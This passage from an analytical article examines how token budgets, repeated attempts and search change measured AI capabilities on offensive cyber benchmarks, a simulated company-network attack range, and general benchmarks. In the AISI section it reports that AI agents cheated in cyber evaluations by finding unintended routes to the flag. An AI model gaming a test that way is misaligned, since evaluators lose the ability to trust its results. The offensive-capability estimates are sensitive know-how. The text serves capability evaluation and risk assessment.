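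| Workflow refinement | Beforehand | The model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls how it plans and uses tools |

Compute spent during a task helps only with that task, whereas a better-trained model or a better workflow can be reused on others.

### An old model on three sets of tasks

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model, in an existing CTF scaffold after removing the tool for giving up. By default, they made 12 runs per task with 20 rounds each.

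The easiest tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. Ten were unsolvable, mostly because they needed servers that no longer existed. Wei and colleagues divided the other 90 by difficulty into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. They also used 200 challenges from a New York University competition (NYU CTF) and the 40 Cybench challenges, which come from four other competitions.

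Qwen's scores are now outdated. Even before this experiment, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had reported a 95% solve rate on 85 InterCode tasks with OpenAI models, better tools and up to five attempts. The experiment is still useful because it compared several uses of compute on the same model.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

These are the success rates for single attempts of different lengths, calculated from the paper's counts of failed tasks:

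| Task set | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (36 test tasks) | 48% | 55% | 58% |
| NYU CTF (200 tasks) | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.3% |

The paper's main baseline for InterCode with 20 rounds is 58%, not 55%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Longer attempts changed how the agent failed more than how often it failed. On NYU CTF, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds cut the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of rounds from 131 to about 73, but it solved only about two more tasks. More runs ended because the agent's output broke the format the scaffold required, or because its history exceeded the model's context window. In one InterCode run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent gave the same response from the fifth round to the last. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 80 rounds, success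 on InterCode stopped improving at 40. The scaffold caused part of this plateau, which might have come at a different point if the scaffold had shortened the history or interrupted repetition.

Allowing more attempts helped much more, with ten attempts of 20 rounds raising success on InterCode from 58% to 81%. Turtayev and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their simplest agent, which used GPT-4o and solved 30% of tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. They also tried a tree search that tested five candidate actions at each step, resetting the environment and repeating the earlier commands for each. It did no better than their best agent without tree search, and they found that repeated attempts worked better on these fairly simple tasks.

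The best use of the 8 GPU-hours raised Qwen's InterCode score by more than 40% relative to its baseline of 58%, to at least 81%. Qwen therefore solved about 29 of the 36 test tasks instead of 21.

### Refining the prompt or simply trying again

In prompt refinement, the model reads its latest failed trajectory and any earlier advice. It then writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the scaffold adds this to the next prompt. The table shows how many of the 36 InterCode tasks remained unsolved on average:

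| Method | 1 attempt | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 15.1 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 16.2 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Refinement was ahead from the second attempt onward, but always by less than one task. The two methods are identical on the first attempt because the model has not yet written any advice, so the 1.1-task difference there must be due to chance. After ten attempts the difference was smaller, at 0.3 tasks.

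The same number of attempts can use different amounts of compute. The budget of 8 GPU-hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds, 15 refined attempts, or 5 plain attempts of 50 rounds. Wei and colleagues report that refinement scored highest of the five methods at this budget, beating plain repetition with fewer than half as many attempts. They conclude that pass@k, which assumes independent attempts, can understate what an attacker could achieve.

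That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. Refinement was barely ahead after ten attempts, and the remaining budget allowed only 5 more refined attempts, compared with 23 more plain ones. There is much stronger evidence that repeated attempts of either kind produce a large gain.

### The coverage law

Coverage is another name for pass@k averaged over all tasks. Wei and colleagues describe its growth with a formula:

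coverage ≈ exp(a · k^−b).

For coverage to rise with k, a must be negative and b positive. (The paper gives b as negative, apparently by mistake.) The formula comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. The formula fitted most of that study's curves well, but not all.

Fitting the formula to Qwen's InterCode results for one and ten plain attempts gives a = −0.54 and b = 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 75% for five attempts, which is what Wei and colleagues measured. Extending the curve gives 92% for 100 attempts and 97% for 1,000. The first nine extra attempts add just over 22 percentage points, the next 90 add 11, and the next 900 add 5.

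Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the gains shrink so slowly. If an agent has probability p of solving a particular task in one attempt, it fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability falls exponentially with k, so a task is soon solved unless p is very small. But tasks differ in difficulty, and after the first few attempts most of the unsolved ones are very hard. They prove that coverage follows the formula at large k if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. A small b means many tasks are very hard and coverage keeps rising slowly for a long time.

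Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks with probability 50% per attempt and the other half with probability 1%. Coverage is 51% after 5 attempts and 55% after 10, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a plateau, but it rises to 82% after 100.

Twelve runs per task reveal little about the harder half of the tasks. A task with a 1% chance of success fails all 12 runs 89% of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks and calculating the rest of the curve from it. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated b as accurately as the usual one while using 100 to 10,000 times less compute. However, the formula approaches 100% as k grows, and real coverage may not. Brown and colleagues found that one family of small models solved none of the programming problems in their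 tests, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

### Environments that cannot be reset

Wei and colleagues call an environment "non-stateful" if it can be reset and "stateful" if the effects of earlier actions remain. For example, an attacker can examine a program on their own computer any number of times, but a real login page may lock the account after several failures.

In an environment that cannot be reset, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt (k = 1). Qwen's relevant InterCode score is then 58%. A report that gave its ten-attempt score of 81% as the chance of success against a live system would overstate the danger. Extra rounds may not help either if the agent has already made a mistake it cannot undo. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) gives the simple example of a grid game in which stepping on a trap ends the episode.

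Resets need care even in a test. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating agents, warns that traces of earlier tasks can make results depend on task order. The system also turns off automatic retries when attempts share a memory, because a failed attempt may have changed that memory.

The objection that real targets cannot be reset is weaker when an attacker can build a similar system, make mistakes there, and approach the real target only once. The experiment used self-training and workflow refinement to measure how much this preparation helps, with the 54 practice tasks standing in for the similar system.

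Workflow refinement raised single-attempt success on the test tasks from 55% to 63% after two revisions, and seven more revisions did not raise it further. Each revision took about 2 GPU-hours to test on the practice tasks, so a budget of 8 GPU-hours covered only about three revisions.

Self-training used 7.1 GPU-hours, mostly to train on just 33 successful trajectories. Wei and colleagues report that five passes over this data improved test scores for every number of attempts, but by their own counts, single attempts left 16.2 tasks unsolved before training and 16.8 after. After ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating itself twice as often as before, and extra attempts helped it less. The models that Qin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had lost variety in the same way.

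Preparation therefore added about 8 points to a single attempt, while repeated attempts added more than 20 in an environment that allows resets. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two kinds of environment separately. In a later article, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes the range of results an attacker could achieve within a budget as a "bubble" around the model. He suggests that this range may show better than a single score which harms a developer could have foreseen, which matters in American negligence law.

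The practice and test tasks came from the same competition, so preparation probably helped more than it would against an unfamiliar system. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) warns that defensive agents trained in a simulator may likewise do worse on a real network that behaves differently. A live target may also respond to an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent compromised every machine in an undefended test network, but its success fell to between 0% and 55% when another agent defended the network.

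An attacker with many possible targets needs resets less. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries once on each of 100 systems has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who set k to 1 should therefore say whether they mean one attempt per target or one attempt in total.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full five-way comparison on a 2026 model, but several papers have tested parts of it. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how success within a single run depends on spending. They ran newer models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a $2.10 limit per run, then counted how many runs would have succeeded under a $0.80 limit. The agents did not know their budget, so the lower limit would not have changed their behaviour before they reached it.

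| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

Longer runs barely helped Qwen on Cybench, but they greatly helped two of these three models. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run and was still solving new challenges after more than 800, so a limit of 30 rounds would have hidden much of its ability. GPT-5.5 had little to gain from longer runs because it solved most challenges with little compute.

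A larger budget does not help when a model refuses the task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused in 106 of 117 runs. It scored 87.2% in a later test, after OpenAI had verified the evaluators' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may also have changed between the two tests.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark based on vulnerabilities in real software, also found diminishing returns. Extending the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success substantially, and extending it to 90 added less. The ranking of models depended on the budget, since Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly with small budgets because its tokens were expensive but could do best with large ones. On tasks that agents had failed once, a fresh attempt with a summary of the failure and targeted feedback improved success by 5 to 7 points, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

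Two newer papers give some support for learning from failures over simply retrying. *CyberEvolver* (2026) compared agents that revise themselves with agents that simply retry, allowing each up to 16 runs per challenge. In some settings, the self-revising agents solved more challenges with fewer tokens, partly because they stopped as soon as they found the flag. Outside security, *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that agents that learned from their mistakes were more accurate than agents that simply retried, with a similar number of runs or fewer. But the number of runs leaves out the compute used for reflection and training, so this result does not settle which method is better at equal compute.

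Preparation is more expensive to test on current benchmarks. *SelfOp* (2026) has a model improve its own instructions on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, without help from a stronger model. One pass through the full set costs about $3,000, more than 80 times Wei and colleagues' entire budget, so the experiment used only 344 tasks.

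## The UK AI Security Institute's token-budget sweeps

Wei and colleagues gave an old model a few dozen short attempts per task. AISI has tested much newer models with tens of millions of tokens per attempt, first on cyber tasks and then in other subjects. It published the results in three parts in 2026: a March post with Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models; a controlled study in June by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI; and AISI's *More compute, more capability* in early July. The second and third reuse AISI's earlier cyber runs, so the three publications do not independently confirm each other on cyber tasks.

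### Cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens

For the March post, AISI and Irregular each tested models from before and during November 2025 on part of their private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. An attempt this long produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, so AISI's scaffold used compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary.

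Success rates rose with the token budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks. The average success rate may have risen by less than 8 percentage points, since agents may not have solved those tasks on every attempt. If they succeeded in one attempt out of five, those tasks would add only 1.6 points to the average.

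Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 5.4 points. At the same rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

The average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and no run cost more than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 per run, 71 tasks with five runs each would cost about $3,550 per model. An evaluator can afford that, but 25 times as much would be about $89,000. AISI has since released a tool called optstop, which saves money by ceasing to repeat a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

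AISI cautions that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Some successes may also be the result of cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more time to find an unintended route to the flag, so evaluators should read the transcripts of late successes before counting them.

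### What a success costs

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one task and its tokens cost $1 per million. Ten attempts succeed after 5 million tokens each, twenty after 10 million, ten after 20 million and five after 50 million. The other 55 never succeed and run until they reach the token limit.

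| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | $200 | – |
| 5 million | 10 | $500 | $50 |
| 10 million | 30 | $950 | $32 |
| 20 million | 40 | $1,650 | $41 |
| 50 million | 45 | $3,450 | $77 |

As the token limit rises, the cost per successful attempt first falls and then rises. The agent rarely finishes under a low limit, while under a high one most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on their own difficult challenges, and AISI suggests looking for the limit with the lowest cost per success as a way to measure capability without overspending.

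The token budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a thrifty attacker would choose if they could retry freely, but the success rate at that budget understates what the model can do. In the example, the agent succeeds 30% of the time at that budget, which is 10 million tokens, and 45% of the time with 50 million. The last five successes cost an extra $1,800, or $360 each, and someone with a valuable target might well pay that. An attacker who gets only one attempt would also choose the largest budget they could afford, to maximize their chance of success.

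### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill. To test whether agents can combine many skills, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) finished in 6 of 10 attempts,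 and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between 3 and 6 finishes could easily be chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, which no model had done before.

No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, an evaluator would have seen models complete some of the steps but not all of them.

Whether 100 million tokens is enough depends on the model. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues analysed runs from the newer checkpoint and found that it levelled off at a high average, short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because it was too weak to get further, while the other three models were still improving. All these results are for an easy target, since the range has no active defenders and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms.

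### How the time horizon depends on the budget

AISI summarises cyber progress with an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. AISI fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. To find the horizon for a smaller token budget, it counts a run as a success only if the agent finished within that budget.

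AISI's regular estimates use a budget of 2.5 million tokens, at which Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says it sets such a low limit to keep results comparable over the years, and because without it recent models solve too many of the tasks for a horizon to be calculated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

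For the July post, AISI recalculated the horizons with larger budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best current models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

For models from the past year, the growth trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives this as a doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. If the horizon doubled three times in a year at the small budget, it would become 8 times as long. At the large budget, it would double 4.8 times and become about 28 times as long. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget understates their capabilities more than those of older models.

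AISI also looked at why small budgets affect long tasks most. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the cheapest successful run on each. The number of tokens rose with human working time according to a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These examples are only a rough guide because they rise faster than that ratio implies. By that ratio, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

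Multiplying the token budget by 20 multiplied the horizon by only six or seven. The formula would imply a factor of at least 20 if tokens were the only limit, so agents probably fail at long tasks for other reasons as well, such as mistakes they never notice.

AISI may also have too few long tasks to measure the increase properly. In May its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that suite, so both it and the 60% figure depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for either number.

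### Six models on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether large budgets also help outside cybersecurity. They used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks were these:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Completes jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
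| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes existing software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Responds to difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |

Six models each made five runs on each of 398 tasks in each of two conditions, for a total of 23,880 runs. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. The analysis also included AISI's existing results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten models and up to 50 million tokens, and on "The Last Ones", with five models.

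An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine that answer or try something quite different. The scaffold ended the run if a language model judged three or more answers in a row equivalent.

McFadyen and colleagues call the cyber tasks and the first three benchmarks "stateful", meaning that files and programs persist during a run, but each new run starts from a fresh copy. Wei and colleagues used the same word for environments that nobody can reset, and McFadyen and colleagues' results do not apply to those.

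They drew each budget curve from the time of an agent's best answer. If run i reaches its best score s_i after κ_i tokens, its contribution at a budget of t tokens is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs, so an evaluator can draw the whole curve from runs at the largest budget, without separate runs at each smaller one. On most benchmarks, s_i is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

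Such a curve cannot fall, because an agent that replaces a right answer with a wrong one still gets credit. This scoring is reasonable for a flag but generous for an exam question. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro.

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, they calculated its slope over the second half of the budget:

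g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called the curve flat if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, this means that the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

Many curves were flat even by this strict standard, including those of all six models on HealthBench and, without feedback, five of the six on Humanity's Last Exam. But a curve could count as still rising because of only one or two late successes. On the capture-the-flag tasks, each model made 71 × 5 = 355 runs, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough. On FrontierMath, which had only 60 runs per model and condition, one late success was enough. The curves of all ten models were still rising on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were those of all six on TerminalBench. This is evidence that the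 limit cut off some successes, but it doesn't show that a larger budget would add many more.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

McFadyen and colleagues then asked how much their budgets added to the limits other evaluators commonly use. For benchmarks that limit time or turns instead of tokens, they measured how many tokens their own agents had used when the limit would have applied.

| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Average gain beyond the usual limit |
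|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 0.3 points |

Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

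Most of the apparent contradiction between the July post and the first two rows of the table comes from their different starting budgets. In the post, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The post reports a 22% increase on Humanity's Last Exam with up to 5 million tokens, but the controlled study found a gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark, over a wider range of token budgets. On the software benchmarks, where scores ended near 66%, a 25% relative increase is about 13 points, or 4 points per doubling of the budget.

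If that growth had continued steadily, TerminalBench would have gained 1.8 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, which is close to the measured 1.3. SWE-Bench Pro would have gained 3.7 points between 16 and 30 million, but it gained only 0.3. The starting points therefore explain the small gain on TerminalBench, whereas the curve for SWE-Bench Pro flattened.

Even so, the flat curve is weak evidence of what 30 million tokens could achieve, because few runs used that many. On SWE-Bench Pro, 0.3% of runs with feedback and 7.9% of those without ran out of tokens. Almost all the other unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. The web agents that stopped searching with most of their calls unused had the same problem. On TerminalBench, where success was still rising, 13.2% of runs with feedback and 34.5% of those without used up their budget.

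TerminalBench agents also gain more than the 1.3 points over an ordinary test, because the upper end of the usual range corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours. Few tasks have a limit that long, and the median is 15 minutes.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

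They estimated how each of the three changed with a model's release date. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens to solve a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
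| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is true across the six benchmarks, but on the cyber tasks efficiency also improved greatly. Even on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the token saving was about 60%. If a model needs far fewer tokens for an attack, people with less money can afford to carry it out, even if the model's score at a large budget stays the same.

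Reach and reliability are also hard to separate. If a model solves a task in 10% of its runs, it has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, so the task will usually count as out of reach. A newer model that solves the same task in 40% of its runs has a 66% chance. Some of the measured improvement in reach may therefore be better reliability on tasks that the older models could already solve occasionally. An attacker who can retry would benefit from those occasional successes.

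According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though they do better on average.

### Telling the agent whether it was right

Letting an agent submit more than one answer raised success on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures average the runs with and without feedback. How much the feedback itself helped varied a great deal:

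| Benchmark | Gain from further answers, no feedback | Gain from further answers, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Only the first two differences are statistically clear. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents that were told an answer was wrong kept trying others, and needed 12 or 13 answers to get most of their gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, on which an agent could have tried every option. On TerminalBench, agents with feedback got most of their gain by the fifth answer, and agents without it by the fourteenth.

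On the cyber tasks, AISI always told the agent whether it had succeeded. A real intruder would usually know this too, but someone asking about chemistry or biology often would not. An evaluation with feedback in those subjects would measure the agent together with an expert who already knows the answers. Scoring was also generous in the runs without feedback, since the agent got credit for a right answer even if it later abandoned it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of this credit on some benchmarks.

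### Splitting the budget among ten runs

McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare one long trajectory with several short ones. They divided the total budget equally among 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it within its share. These are the results at the full budget:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
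|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |

Splitting a token budget across ten runs helps only if each run is long enough to finish the task. An agent can answer an exam question within a few tens of thousands of tokens, so a tenth of the budget is plenty. Repairing a large program takes longer, so one run that finishes is more useful than ten that each stop halfway.

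The gain on HealthBench is probably overstated. A language model scores the answers, and a task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes, which rewards scores that are too high by chance, as in a beam search with a noisy scorer. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the scoring errors should cancel out because the model is about as likely to score too high as too low, but that would apply to an average of all the runs. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. If they were independent, the highest of ten errors would average about 0.37. The true effect is smaller because errors on the same question were correlated. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since its judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models.

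On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. McFadyen and colleagues think newer models make better use of a long run. Part of the pattern may arise simply because a model that already solves most tasks in one run has less to gain from ten. With only six models, the trends are uncertain, and even the strongest, on TerminalBench, would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

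Longer trajectories may still lose their advantage at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions with Elo, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. This is because, if one group has n attempts and another has 10n, the best of all 11n is equally likely to be any one of them, so it comes from the larger group with odds of 10 to 1.

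All four systems kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets each gained fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. Continuing a trajectory then improved the result more slowly than a tenfold increase in independent attempts would have, assuming someone could recognise the best attempt.

### Software tasks with much larger budgets

METR found smaller gains from large budgets than AISI did. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks with 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest evaluation budget until then. The model benefited from the first 5 million tokens, but the rest added only a little. METR judged that this model and the others in the comparison were unlikely to benefit from even larger budgets. In the March post, AISI cited METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings would hold for all software engineering.

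Part of the difference may come from how the two organisations used tokens. METR's scaffold normally requests several candidate actions at once, but this model's interface did not support that, so each action used more tokens than usual. A budget of 32 million tokens therefore covered fewer actions than it normally would. METR also tried a simple scaffold with compaction, the technique AISI relied on, and this scaffold appeared to perform worse than METR's usual one.

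Task length probably matters as well. The model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens. On tasks of a few hours, successful attempts will often finish before 32 million tokens.

The scaffold is also a limitation of AISI's work. McFadyen and colleagues, who describe their results as a conservative lower bound, used one simple scaffold for every model, without beam search, verifier-guided search, or branching within a run. These methods might raise a flat curve, particularly where agents stopped because they kept repeating themselves.

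Agents benefit from very large budgets on software tasks that take people weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs without access to the original code. Its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, which is 200 times AISI's token limit for capture-the-flag tasks. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

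The original programs may have been in the models' training data, which would make these tasks easier than new ones. Epoch screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they did not appear to have memorised and failed to rebuild some that they did appear to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, though Epoch cannot rule out that it helped.

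## How search changes the gap between hand-coded and learned policies

When an agent fails a task at every budget, the task may be unsolvable, as some InterCode challenges were. An evaluator can rule this out by hand-coding a policy that completes the task. The number of steps that policy takes is then a large enough budget for the task. If the policy succeeds only some of the time, its success rate also provides a reference score for a trained model.

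The gap between the hand-coded and learned policies' scores depends on how much search each policy gets and on the scale the evaluator uses to measure it.

### What repeated attempts do to the gap

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and a hand-coded program in 50%. Both get the same number of independent attempts, and a verifier detects every success. The last column below uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p.

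| Attempts | Model | Program | Gap in points | Model's failure rate divided by program's | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 75% | 39 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 67% | 97% | 30 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% | 11 | 110 | 4.8 |

Each attempt multiplies the model's failure rate by 0.8 and the program's by 0.5, so after k attempts the gap between their success rates is 0.8^k − 0.5^k. This gap is widest at two attempts and then shrinks, but only because the program has almost no room left to improve. The ratio between their failure rates keeps growing, and so does the gap in log-odds.

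An evaluator who reported only the scores at ten attempts might conclude that search had nearly closed the gap, although the model still fails 110 times as often. The 11-point gap matters more to someone who needs a single success. The other two scales are better for judging whether search helped the weaker policy more than the stronger one.

On hard tasks the gap can keep widening over many more attempts. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts and the program on 5%, the gap grows from 4 percentage points at one attempt to 54 at forty, when their chances of at least one success are 33% and 87%.

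All this assumes that the program behaves differently from one attempt to the next. A program that always takes the same actions gains nothing from repetition. If it solves the same half of the tasks every time, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the model overtakes it at the fourth attempt, by which point it is expected to have solved 59% of the tasks. Before comparing the two, an evaluator should check that the program can benefit from extra search.

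### The same search for hand-coded and learned players

In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) added the same search method to hand-coded and learned players of the card game Hanabi. None of the players was a language model, but the experiment directly tests how the gap between the two kinds of player changes when both use search.

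In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give hints about a teammate's cards, but hints are limited, so good players also infer information from what their teammates play and discard.

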